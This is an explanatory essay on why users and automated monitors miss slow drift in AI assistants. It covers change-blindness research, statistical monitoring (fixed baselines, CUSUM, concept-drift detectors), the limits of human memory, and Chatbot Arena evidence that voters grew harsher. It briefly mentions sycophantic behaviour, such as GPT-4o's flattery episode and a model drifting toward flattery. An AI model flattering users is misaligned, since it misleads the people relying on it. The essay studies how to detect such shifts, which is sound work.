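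Two other participants show that some people can notice a change from the text alone, while others need a display. One had only the static chart, which showed slight empathy. Partway through, this person asked about retirement savings, and the model's empathy score fell to −0.65 and stayed low. The participant found the model "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7, close to the model's later scores. The other expected an empathetic model and predicted a score of +0.4, but watched the live chart swing with each new question and gave a final rating of −0.4, close to the model's average of −0.46. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate how people used the displays, so the cases do not show how common either experience is.

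The live display's cue was meant to supply the missing event. After each message, a label in the chat named the trait that had moved most since the previous turn, and parts of the chart pulsed. The researchers added it because they expected people to miss changes in the chart too. But such a cue favours sudden shifts. In the flattery example, a trait that rises by 0.03 a turn would not trigger the cue when another trait moved more, which would happen on almost every turn. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the cue looked back only one step and recommend showing changes over the whole conversation.

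The study did not test whether slow drift is harder to notice than sudden drift, because nobody controlled how quickly the chatbot changed. Participants rated the chatbot as a whole and were not asked whether or when it had changed. They had also been told to pay attention to how its personality changed, which few ordinary users would do. The evidence therefore concerns how people misjudge a chatbot that can shift, in two ten-minute chats with one small model. It supports the claim that people are poor at judging a model's internal state from its replies, but only indirectly supports the claim that they miss gradual change.

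### From seconds to weeks

The percentages from the visual experiments do not carry over to AI products, so we cannot infer that 15% of users would notice a slow change in ChatGPT. The viewers had less than half a minute and only one chance to notice a change, whereas users have weeks, can save old answers and can hear from others who have noticed something.

In other respects, users have the harder task. Only one thing changed in each photograph, while a model's answers vary even when the model has not changed. Viewers knew to look for a change, whereas most users are trying to get something else done. The changing object also stayed in view the whole time, but a user sees separate answers, hours or days apart, and so cannot see the change happen even when looking in the right place. In this respect, use over weeks resembles the interrupted condition more than the gradual one, with a gap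 of days instead of a quarter of a second. Users have to compare the answers from memory, which is itself prone to error over such periods.

The distinction between two ways of detecting change carries over best to AI systems. A large, sudden change can attract attention on its own, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did within days in April 2025. To notice a small or slow change, someone has to remember or record the earlier state and compare it with the present one. The visual experiments give good evidence that people often fail to notice changes this second way even when they are trying, over intervals so short that forgetting should hardly matter. It is reasonable to expect them to do worse over weeks, but this is an extrapolation. A direct test would give two groups of users the same total change in an assistant, in one step for the first group and in ten small steps for the second, then ask both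 groups whether anything had changed.

### Nothing to look up

Companies face a similar difficulty when they investigate a problem. If engineers know the day it began, they can look up what they released that day, compare results from before and after, and undo the release. OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o because the update was released on a known date and the previous version still existed.

Without a date for when a decline began, there are many more possible causes to check. Suppose a company makes five changes a week that could affect an assistant's behaviour. If the decline began on a known working day, there is about one change to examine. If it began at some point in the past eight weeks, there are 40. Two changes that each looked harmless in their own tests can also cause a decline together, and 40 changes make 780 possible pairs.

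Gradual change also weakens a before-and-after comparison. Suppose an assistant's success rate falls from 80% to 70% over 60 days. If the whole fall happens on day 30, the results before and after that day differ by ten points. If the rate declines steadily, the first 30 days average 77.5% and the last 30 average 72.5%, a difference of five points. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many results, so the steady decline is harder to establish even though the assistant ends up equally bad. Comparing only the first and last weeks restores most of the difference but leaves far fewer results.

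An event can also mislead people, because those looking for one to explain a change tend to pick the most visible, which may not be the cause. For example, Claude's reasoning text disappeared from one engineer's logs, and this became the leading explanation for a decline that had begun weeks earlier.

A company or a user can make up for the missing event by choosing in advance when to check for changes. Someone who saves an assistant's answers to ten questions today and plans to ask the same questions on the first of every month will compare the answers even if they have noticed nothing unusual. Ten answers are far too few to detect a small shift, but they provide a fixed record of how the assistant used to respond. The pilot participant who closed her eyes used the same method, which worked only because she started before the picture changed.

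## Why do automatic monitors miss slow change?

Many companies test their AI systems automatically on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. These tests aren't affected by people forgetting earlier scores or getting used to lower ones, but they can still miss a slow decline if they compare each result with the wrong baseline or flag only sudden drops.

Some monitors count error messages and time responses but don't measure the quality of answers, so they can miss a slightly wrong reply that arrives on time and without an error. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks. A travel assistant is instructed to recommend non-stop flights first, but after a quiet model update it occasionally fails to do so. The company notices the pattern only weeks later, when user satisfaction has begun to dip. They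 recommend running graded tests at least once a day and tracking the scores over time. Whether this catches slow change depends on how the company compares the scores.

### Three designs that miss a slow decline

Suppose a company gives an assistant 400 new questions of the same kind every week. The assistant starts with a success rate of 80% and loses half a point a week. Each weekly score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 points. The difference between two weekly scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, because chance affects both. (The noise grows slightly as the success rate falls, but the figures below ignore this.)

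If the company sets its alarm at two standard errors, only a fall of at least 5.7 points between two weeks will trigger it. The table shows the results of different comparisons in week 20, when the assistant has lost ten points.

| What the monitor compares with this week's score | Fall needed for an alarm | True fall it could find | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's score | 5.7 | 0.5 | 3.4% |
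| The average of the last four weeks | 4.5 | 1.25 | 7.5% |
| Last week's score, with a stricter limit | 10 | 0.5 | 0.04% |
| The score from the first week | 5.7 | 10 | 94% |

When a company compares the assistant's results with last week's, gradual change almost never sets off an alarm. Chance alone would set one off in 2.3% of weeks, so about two thirds of the alarms would have occurred without any change. If the company repeated the test for both weeks after an alarm, it would find a difference of half a point on average and would probably dismiss the alarm as noise.

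The drift statistic in *RADE* can miss slow change because it compares each version of a system only with the next. If every update changes the type of outcome for 1% of requests, the statistic stays at 1%, even though after ten updates up to 10% of requests could have a different type of outcome than they did originally. Calculating the same statistic between the first version and the latest would reveal the total change.

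A rolling baseline, such as the average of the last four weeks, falls along with the assistant. It lags by two and a half weeks, so the gap between them stays at 1.25 points however long the decline continues. A longer window works better because it lags further behind. In this example, the gap would exceed the alarm threshold only with a window of at least 16 weeks, and a slower drift would need an even longer one. People who treated a slowly rotated scene as normal had a reference point that moved in much the same way.

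Companies that want fewer false alarms may respond only to a large fall within one period. With a ten-point limit, the weekly monitor would raise an alarm about once in 50 years, but the assistant would lose all 80 points in about three years. Badagi and colleagues suggest a daily check that flags any prompt whose score trend declines by more than 5% over seven days. They also say that a pass rate falling from 95% to 80% over a month, for example, warrants investigation. A steady decline of that size would be about 3.5 points a week, too little for their daily check to flag. It would be covered by their separate advice to investigate any score that trends downward for two weeks.

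### Keeping the baseline fixed

When the company compares every score with the first week's, the gap grows by half a point a week and passes 5.7 points in week 12. Chance errors in the scores could make the alarm come earlier or later. An error in the first score matters more than one in a later score, because it affects every comparison. If the first score is two points too low, the alarm comes about four weeks later.

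The company can reduce this risk by running the test ten times at the start, with new questions each time. This lowers the baseline's standard error to 0.6 points and the alarm threshold to 4.2 points, so the true gap exceeds the threshold in week 9.

Asking the same 400 questions every week would also help. If 10% of the answers flip between right and wrong by chance, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 1.6 points instead of 2.8. The comparison with the first week then passes its threshold in week 7. Comparing each week with the previous one remains almost useless, because the weekly change is still only half a point and the threshold is 3.2.

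Another option is to fit a straight line through all the scores. With n weekly scores, the standard error of the line's slope is

2 / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

points per week. After nine readings, the true slope of half a point is 1.9 standard errors, and after ten it is 2.3. The trend therefore reaches the two-standard-error threshold at the tenth reading, three weeks before the simple comparison with a single first score. A line fitted to only the latest ten weeks would work too, since a steady decline has the same slope in every ten-week stretch. A moving window therefore hides steady drift when the monitor compares levels, but not when it measures the slope over a long enough period.

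### Adding up small shortfalls

Factories faced this problem long before AI companies did. The earliest control charts, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, compare each measurement with fixed limits without using earlier measurements. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), this makes the charts simple but can cause unacceptable delays when the change is small. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up the evidence from successive measurements.

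To detect a fall in the weekly score, the company keeps a running total C, which starts at zero. Each week it updates the total using the rule

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (T − xₜ) − k)

where T is the target score, here 80, and xₜ is this week's score. The allowance k is a small amount subtracted every week so that ordinary variation does not build up. The company raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. Because the total can never go below zero, a run of good weeks does not build up credit that would hide a later decline.

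The usual allowance is half the fall that the company wants to detect. It comes from comparing how likely a score is after a fall of δ points with how likely it is before the fall. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods is (δ/σ²) × (T − xₜ − δ/2). A score is therefore evidence of a fall only if it is more than δ/2 below the target T. CUSUM adds up this evidence, leaving out the constant factor δ/σ².

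Suppose the company sets k to 1 because it wants to detect a fall of two points, and chooses 10 for h. The measured scores below are invented, with typical chance variation around the true scores.

| Week | True score | Measured score | Shortfall from 80 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5 | 81.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 80.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 78.0 | 76.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
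| 5 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 |

CUSUM raises an alarm in week 8, although the score never fell by more than four points from one week to the next and never reached 5.7 points below the target. Without chance variation, its running total would still have passed 10 in week 8.

With these settings, an unchanged assistant would trigger a false alarm about once every 930 weeks (18 years), by a standard approximation, compared with once every 44 weeks under a two-standard-error rule. To give false alarms as rarely, a rule that looks at each weekly score alone would need a threshold 6.1 points below 80, which the true score does not reach until week 13.

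CUSUM also detects slower declines, but later. If the assistant lost a quarter of a point a week, with no chance variation, the total would pass 10 in week 13, after a loss of 3.25 points. JMP's software documentation page *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for gradual drift without a sudden shift. But the target must stay fixed. If the company used last week's score as the target, the average shortfall would be half a point, less than the allowance, and the total would keep returning to zero.

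CUSUM's advantage over a single-reading (Shewhart) chart is greater when a small change happens once and then persists. The software company SigmaXL calculates that CUSUM needs an average of 9.93 readings to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with 43.89 for a Shewhart chart. In the weekly example, CUSUM would take about ten weeks on average to detect a permanent fall from 80% to 78%, and a Shewhart chart would take about ten months.

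### Why small changes take so long to detect

Any monitor has to balance speed against false alarms, because a lower threshold catches a decline sooner but also turns more chance variation into alarms. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), Lorden studied how short the delay can be for a given limit on false alarms. He measured the average delay in the worst case, across all possible change times and earlier readings. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that Lorden showed CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare, and that George Moustakides later proved no method does better by this measure.

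For a sudden, lasting fall of δ points in scores with standard deviation σ, the delay is then roughly

2σ² × ln(B) / δ²

where B is the average number of readings between false alarms. Each reading after the fall adds, on average, δ²/(2σ²) to the evidence of a change. To keep false alarms B readings apart, the company has to wait until the evidence reaches about ln(B). Halving the fall therefore makes the delay about four times as long, just as it quadruples the sample needed for a before-and-after comparison. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed number of weeks, which is larger for smaller falls.

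The formula is accurate only when B is very large. The delays in the next table come from a more precise approximation, with the allowance set to half the fall in each row.

| Sudden fall from 80% | Delay with one false alarm a year | Delay with one false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2 points | 5 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 1 point | 11 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 0.5 points | 20 weeks | 66 weeks |

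Veeravalli and Banerjee plot an even smaller change, in which the average of a noisy sequence shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th sample. The shift is invisible in the plot, and a method that is optimal under certain assumptions needs about 500 more samples to detect it. At that rate, the weekly test would take almost ten years to detect a fall of 0.2 points.

Real monitors often take longer to detect a change than the theoretical minimum. The classical results assume that readings switch abruptly from one known distribution to another, and Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, restrict their survey to this case. A company monitoring an assistant doesn't know how large a change will be or whether it will be abrupt. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) shows how much wrong assumptions can lengthen the delay. It looks for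 the point within a single answer at which a model starts to make things up. The theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens, but a version of CUSUM that wrongly assumed the data followed a bell curve took 41.

### Gradual change in research on concept drift

Machine learning researchers have studied similar problems under the name "concept drift", which usually means a change in the relation between a system's inputs and the correct outputs. For example, a spam filter that stays the same makes more mistakes when spammers change their wording. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that language models need a broader notion, because the model, its tools, the documents it consults and its refusal policy can change as well as the users' requests.

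This research often uses "gradual" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. In gradual drift, old and new behaviour alternate, and the new becomes more frequent. When behaviour passes through intermediate stages, researchers call the drift incremental. A staged rollout, in which more and more users receive a new version, is gradual in the narrow sense, while the steady weekly decline in the example is incremental.

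A common detector from 2004, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), tracks a system's error rate since the last alarm and compares it with the lowest level reached. It detects abrupt change well but has difficulty with very slow change, because a long good history dilutes the recent decline. If the assistant had been stable for 20 weeks before declining for 12, its success rate would be down six points by the end, but its average over all 32 weeks would be down only 1.2.

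In 2006 Baena-García and colleagues proposed the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) to improve the detection of gradual change. It measures the number of answers from one mistake to the next, which averages five when 20% of answers are wrong and four when 25% are wrong. EDDM adds two standard deviations to this average and reports drift when the result falls below 90% of its highest value so far. For the assistant, this would happen when the average error rate had risen from 20% to about 22%. The greater sensitivity also makes EDDM more prone to false alarms when the data are noisy.

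Drift within one conversation is harder for these methods to detect because there are so few readings. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM, DDM and three other detectors on 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track something, such as a budget or an inventory. When the models saw the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions did not get harder. The right answers would not be available in real use, so Şenol also monitored signs of trouble that do not depend on them, including whether a model contradicted itself and how similar its repeated replies were. Contradictions increased far less than mistakes did, and the replies became more alike, which can happen when a model settles on a wrong figure and keeps repeating it.

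None of the detectors gave a reliable early warning across the models, and a single conversation could reveal only very large drops in accuracy. The main version of the monitor averaged over 20 turns, so it produced its first reading when most of the accuracy had already been lost. Even with an answer key, an average over 20 turns at 60% accuracy has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Combining many conversations would reduce this noise, but the warning would be about the system in general and might come too late for the person in any one conversation.

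### What a fixed baseline costs

A fixed set of questions gradually stops representing what users ask. An assistant might keep the same score on last year's questions while getting worse at this year's tasks. *RADE* recommends testing every update on a permanent set and a fresh one. If the score falls on both, the system has probably changed. If it falls only on the fresh set, users' requests may have become harder.

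A company that replaces its old questions can test both sets in the same week to estimate how much easier or harder the new ones are. With 400 questions in each set, this estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points. After four replacements, the accumulated standard error is 5.7 points, as large as the alarm threshold in the original example. Running both sets for longer reduces the error but requires more testing.

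Planned updates create a similar problem. A company may accept a one-point loss in exchange for a faster assistant and then take the new score as its baseline. If it does this after every release, it compares each version only with the one before. Keeping the original score as well lets the company see the total loss.

Questions used for a long time may also leak into a provider's training data. A model that has learned the answers will score higher without getting better at the task. If 10% of the test questions leaked and the model then answered them all correctly, its score would rise from 80% to 82%, enough to hide four weeks of the decline. The company can avoid this risk by using questions it has never sent to the provider, but only the first time it uses them.

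Companies also need to monitor more than one measure, since an overall score can hide a decline in a single trait, as it did in Kaplan's experiments. But with 20 independent measures and a two-standard-error rule, an unchanged system would set off at least one false alarm in 37% of weeks. Adding more rules for the same measure has a similar drawback. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, extra tests help a Shewhart chart detect small shifts but cause frequent false alarms.

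To reduce that 37% to 5%, the company would have to raise each threshold from 2 to 2.8 standard errors. The comparison with the first week would then trigger an alarm only at a fall of 7.9 points, which the assistant reaches in week 16 instead of week 12. The delay is shorter with CUSUM. To run it on 20 measures with the same overall rate of false alarms as before, the company would have to raise h from 10 to about 16, and without chance variation the total would pass that level in week 10 instead of week 8.

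## How well can users recall what a model used to do?

A monitor can store its first score and compare every later score with it, but most chatbot users keep no scores and have to compare present answers with what they remember of earlier ones. No published study appears to have measured how accurately people recall a chatbot's behaviour after weeks or months. The case that they recall it poorly is inferred from psychology, medicine and ecology, and from a few experiments with other AI systems.

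### What a user would have to remember

To detect drift from memory, a user has to know how often a model used to do something, and one striking answer reveals little about that. If a model's refusal rate for borderline requests rises from 30% to 40%, as in the earlier example, someone who makes 40 such requests in March and 40 in June would get about 12 refusals in March and 16 in June. To compare the two months, they would have to remember how many requests the model answered as well as how many it refused, but they have no reason to take note of requests that go smoothly.

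With exact records, the user would need about 350 requests in each month to detect this rise reliably. Memory adds an error that more requests do not remove. If the user's recollection of the March rate is typically off by ten points, then even with thousands of requests they could reliably detect only a change of about 28 points or more, which is 2.8 times that error.

People seem to form only a rough idea of how often an AI system makes each kind of mistake. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), volunteers used an AI assistant to judge whether videos showed stalled or flowing blood vessels. One version was better at recognising stalled vessels, another was better at flowing ones, and a third was balanced. Whichever version they had used, most people (62%) thought it made both kinds of mistake equally often. Of the 33 people who answered after using an unbalanced version, only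 nine named the kind of vessel it was worse at. Forgetting could explain this, but some people may never have known which of the assistant's answers were wrong.

### The gist and the extremes

After reading hundreds of chatbot answers, people remember a general impression and a few answers that stood out, not the exact wording. The general impression is too vague to reveal a small shift. The answers that stood out are usually the ones that saved or wasted a lot of the user's time, and they are a poor guide to the average because they are unusual.

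*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) summarises older research in which people gave most weight to what came first and last when making an overall judgement. The latest items counted for more when people judged immediately. If the same holds over months of use, a user's opinion of an assistant depends mainly on the first and last few days, and a slow change in between has little influence.

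Users may also give too much weight to a model's failures. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect automated aid is, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless. A user who remembers an earlier version mainly by its worst mistakes will underestimate its reliability and may then miss a real decline. Remembering mainly its best answers may instead lead a user to see a decline that never happened.

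Users also have to separate the assistant's work from their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people who had worked with AI were worse at recalling which ideas were theirs and which were the AI's, especially when they had mixed the two. They were also overconfident in their answers. Someone who corrected half of an assistant's drafts in March could later remember the corrected versions as the assistant's work.

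### How the present changes the remembered past

When people can't remember something directly, they can still work out what it was probably like. The psychologist Michael Ross argued in 1989 that people do this with their own past traits and opinions. They start from what they are like now and apply an implicit theory, an unstated belief about whether such things stay the same or change. If the theory is wrong, the memory will be wrong in a predictable direction.

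The same reasoning could distort memories of a chatbot. Suppose two users have the same experience with a chatbot whose success rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. One assumes that software stays the same until someone announces an update, so they might remember the old rate as 74% and see a decline of only 4 points. The other believes that companies cut costs after every launch, and might remember 88% and see a decline of 18 points.

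Even in a chat lasting a few minutes, users can hold on to their expectations despite what they experience. One participant in the study by Karny and colleagues predicted from a static chart that a chatbot would be mildly sycophantic. During the chat, the model's internal score was far towards the honest end on 10 of 13 turns. Afterwards the participant rated it +0.5 for sycophancy, almost exactly as predicted. The researchers picked this single case as an example of a large error.

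How people are asked about the past affects their answers. Evaluators of training courses often ask people afterwards how skilled they were before the course. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) compared several ways of doing this and found that estimates of a course's effect were most biased when people rated their past and present skill side by side in one survey, and least biased when they rated them in separate surveys. A forum thread titled "Has it got worse since March?" resembles the side-by-side survey, because readers judge the past and present model together and the title suggests what difference they should find.

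Doctors often ask patients whether they have improved since an earlier visit, and researchers have used the replies to check whether a questionnaire can detect improvement. Norman, Stratford and Regehr (1997), in *Methodological problems in the retrospective computation of responsiveness to change*, compared two ways of calculating a questionnaire's sensitivity to change. The first used the average change after treatment. The second sorted patients into changed and unchanged groups by asking them, at the end, how much they had changed. Across eight studies, the average sensitivity was 0.41 by the first method and 1.50 by the second. The second figure depended on how closely the questionnaire agreed with patients' judgements of their own change, and was unrelated to the size of the first.

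One explanation is that patients judge their improvement mainly by how they feel now, as Ross's account would predict, but these figures do not test it. A direct test would compare the judgements with scores from both visits. If patients subtracted the past from the present, their judgements would correlate equally strongly with both scores, positively with the present one and negatively with the earlier one. For example, if the two scores had the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, accurate judgements of change would have correlations of +0.5 and −0.5. If patients relied on the present alone, the negative correlation would disappear. Researchers could run the same test on chatbot users by collecting ratings in March and June and asking in June how much the chatbot had changed.

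### Users who arrive after the change

Ecologists use the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for a gradual lowering of what people consider normal in nature, as each generation takes the conditions it grew up with as its standard. In a 2009 paper, Papworth and colleagues distinguished two causes. In personal amnesia, people forget what they once saw. In generational amnesia, younger people never saw the earlier conditions and nobody passes the knowledge on.

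The evidence for generational amnesia is mixed. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species and found that ideas of normal numbers shifted between generations. Older participants had a more accurate sense of the decline of the house sparrow and the tree pipit, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), and only a few participants showed personal amnesia. By contrast, *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* found that experience had no significant effect on people's beliefs about how common birds were or had been. Its analysis suggested that any effect a larger study might find would be too small to matter much in practice.

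People who start using an AI product after it has changed are like a new generation. They know only the changed version, so they can miss the change without having forgotten anything. Such a generation can form within months. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and more than 700 million according to a figure published later that year. At least two in seven of the later users were therefore not weekly users in April, and they could have noticed a change from the spring version only if they had used it at some other time.

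Long-time users could describe what the product used to be like, but only as well as they remember it. A researcher on the bird study warned in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) that time can distort individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring as a baseline.

### The nearest direct test

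Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice when someone replaces an AI model without telling them. The 252 participants used face recognition to search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, each with one of two models chosen at random. After every search except the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

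The older model returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20, and the newer one was also much better at placing the true matches near the top. The screen showed the previous search's number of results, its speed and the participant's own accuracy rating next to those of the current search, so participants did not need to remember the previous search. They were still right in only 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons.

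Mohanty and colleagues found that people reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not, so their reports were of no use for finding real changes. People were correct more often when the model had changed (57%) than when it had not (38%), but this mostly reflects a general tendency to answer "different".

The accuracy ratings that people gave after each search were more informative. On a scale from −100 to 100, they averaged 33.6 for the newer model and 18.3 for the older one, a difference too large to be chance. But individual ratings varied so much that detecting this difference reliably would take roughly 210 ratings of each model, and each participant gave only eight in total. Almost every search also used a new photograph, so an easy portrait could make the older model look good.

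### Why saved chats help less than expected

Chat histories let users reread a model's exact words instead of relying on memory, but they don't allow a controlled comparison over time. A history usually contains only one answer to each prompt, and the prompts depend on what the user needed that day. If the March chats are about planning a holiday and the June chats are about tax, a difference in quality may come from the subject rather than from a change in the model.

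Users can resend old prompts and compare the new answers with the saved ones, but they have only one saved answer to each prompt. They can sample the current model ten times, while the old model may no longer be available. If they reopen an old conversation, the provider may continue it with a newer model. If the provider updates the model without announcing it, users may not know which chats came before the change.

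The choice of which chats to rerun can make an assistant seem worse when it hasn't changed. Suppose a user has saved 50 good answers from an assistant that succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task. If the user sends the same prompts again to the unchanged assistant, about 10 of the new answers will be bad. To avoid this, the user has to rerun all the old prompts, including those that went badly, or a random sample of them.

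The context may also have changed. Şenol found that models can lose accuracy as a conversation grows, so an answer from late in a long conversation is not comparable with one from a new chat. ChatGPT also stores memories of past conversations, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that most of these memories reflected what users had told it. The same prompt sent from the same account may therefore come with different background information in June than in March, although the paper did not test how this affects the answers.

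Even if users could reproduce a model's old answers exactly, they would judge them by their current standards, which may have risen, as they appear to have done among voters on Chatbot Arena.

### Which records allow a comparison

A useful record contains prompts that the user can repeat exactly, every answer, good or bad, and the date, model name and settings. The user runs each prompt in a fresh conversation with memory switched off. With 100 such prompts and a clear way to mark the answers, a user could reliably detect a fall of about 12 or 13 percentage points in the share of good answers, if 20% of the marks differed between the two dates. That is a large change, but detecting it would not depend on anyone's memory.

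One-word answers can be enough if the user only wants to know whether the model is the same. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified models by comparing their one-word answers to fixed questions with stored profiles. It identified all ten models whose names had been hidden from the scorer when it used 93 to 96 questions per model, with two answers to each, and eight when it used the best 20 questions. A record of such answers would not show whether the model had got better or worse.

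Judging quality requires people to score the answers, and their standards can drift too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) used scored recordings of interviews by an AI agent to estimate monthly trends in nine groups of faults, adjusting for some reviewers being stricter than others. Most groups showed some trend, but only the trend in conversation structure passed the strictest correction for testing nine groups at once. The adjustment for strictness does not remove the effect of a reviewer who becomes stricter over time. A user can reduce that effect by shuffling old and new answers, hiding the dates and scoring them all in one sitting.

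Logs of what a model did depend less on judgement than users' recall does. Laurenzo's complaint about Claude Code, for example, used the number of files the model read before each edit. Logs from different periods are comparable only if the work is similar.

### Users with repetitive work

People who use an assistant for the same job every day may have a much better baseline than these experiments suggest. Their prompts hardly vary, so much less of the variation in answers comes from differences between questions, and they see enough answers for a moderate change to be noticeable.

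Memory also works well when the old success rate was close to 100%, because the gist is then accurate. Suppose an assistant has converted 200 invoices into a spreadsheet without a mistake, and gets three of the next ten wrong. A true failure rate above 1.5% would probably have produced at least one mistake in the first 200. Even at 1.5%, three or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 2,500 batches of ten. The user needs to remember only that the assistant never used to fail. If it used to fail on a fifth of the invoices, three failures in ten would not be unusual.

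Repetition helps only if users find out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. A programmer who tests every piece of code gets such feedback within minutes, while someone who asks for legal or medical advice may never get it.

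Even people who have just done a task many times can be slow to adjust. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants made 30 decisions with an AI assistant whose quality dropped sharply after the twentieth. The share of good final decisions fell from 70% to 21% in the next five trials and recovered only to 33% in the last five. The decisions participants made before seeing the advice showed no comparable fall, so the advice caused the drop. Some participants may have noticed that the advice had become worse without knowing what to do instead.

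Experienced users also disagree about what has changed. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues asked ten active users of a Civil War photo site to compare the two face recognition models for two weeks, with a button to switch between them. This was easier than the comparison most chatbot users face, because they could search for the same photograph with both models. The users preferred the newer model for 54 photographs, the older one for 27 and a combination of both for 19. One user noticed little difference between the models. Another thought the older model was slower because it returned so many more results, but both took the same time.

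## Why do users report decline in models that have not changed?

People can be disappointed by an assistant because its answers have got worse or because they now expect more of it. It is hard to tell which from ordinary use. To separate the two causes, researchers need people to judge the same unchanged models for many months without knowing which model wrote which answer. Chatbot Arena's votes come close to this, although the site was not designed for it.

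### Blind votes on frozen models

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models it has picked, labelled only A and B. The visitor can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names afterwards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the site's public log from May 2023 to August 2024. It kept only votes in which both models were "frozen", meaning either dated snapshots such as `gpt-4-0613` or open models with a single published set of weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

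Their account of a vote has three parts: the quality of each answer as the voter sees it, q_a and q_b, and a threshold r that an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. The voter rejects both answers when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose a voter would give the two answers 6 and 7 out of ten. With a threshold of 5, the voter picks the second answer. With a threshold of 8, the voter rejects both, although neither answer has changed.

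For a given pair of models, "both are bad" votes can become more common for three reasons. Voters may raise their threshold. They may look more closely and see more flaws, which lowers q. Or the answers may be worse, for instance because people ask harder questions. In the preprint, "pickier" describes voters in either of the first two cases, and most of the tests are meant to rule out the third.

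The site kept adding better models, so a simple average over all votes would mix changes in the voters with changes in the models. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each pair only with itself. They fitted the equation

BothBad = α_p + β × months

in which α_p is a separate starting level for each pair p, and β is the monthly change that the pairs share.

### Same models, harsher verdicts

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

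Across all models on the site, however, the share hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Answers had improved over that period, and a typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from the earlier one. But voters had also become harsher, which roughly offset the improvement.

The assistant in the earlier monitoring example lost half a point a week, or about 2.2 points a month. A company that judged a frozen model by votes like these would see an apparent decline about four fifths as fast.

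The figure of 1.71 is less certain than its small standard error suggests, though the direction of the trend is much better established than its speed. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half of the votes concern pairs that were on the site together for about two months or less, so the long trend is assembled from many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. The share also rose unevenly, jumping by 5.0 points when GPT-4o first appeared in May 2024 and by 8.7 points in the last week of the log, when traffic on the site surged. Leaving out that week reduces the overall trend to 1.56.

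### Why the ranking stayed the same

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and this proportion showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13).

A hundred votes on a typical pair might have changed during 2024 roughly as follows. These illustrative numbers match the average levels and the rise of about 14 points over the 7.4 months in the data.

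| | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 10 | 24 |
| Tie | 19 | 19 |
| Stronger model wins | 47 | 38 |
| Weaker model wins | 24 | 19 |
| Stronger model's share of the wins | 66% | 67% |

A voter choosing between two answers on the same screen can compare them directly, but a voter deciding whether an answer is good enough must rely on a remembered standard, which can shift without the voter noticing. Psychologists have long found comparative judgements more stable for this reason. Someone who says that ChatGPT is worse than it was in March is also relying on memory, because the March answer is not on the screen. Their judgement is therefore closer to a vote that "both are bad" than to a vote that "A is better".

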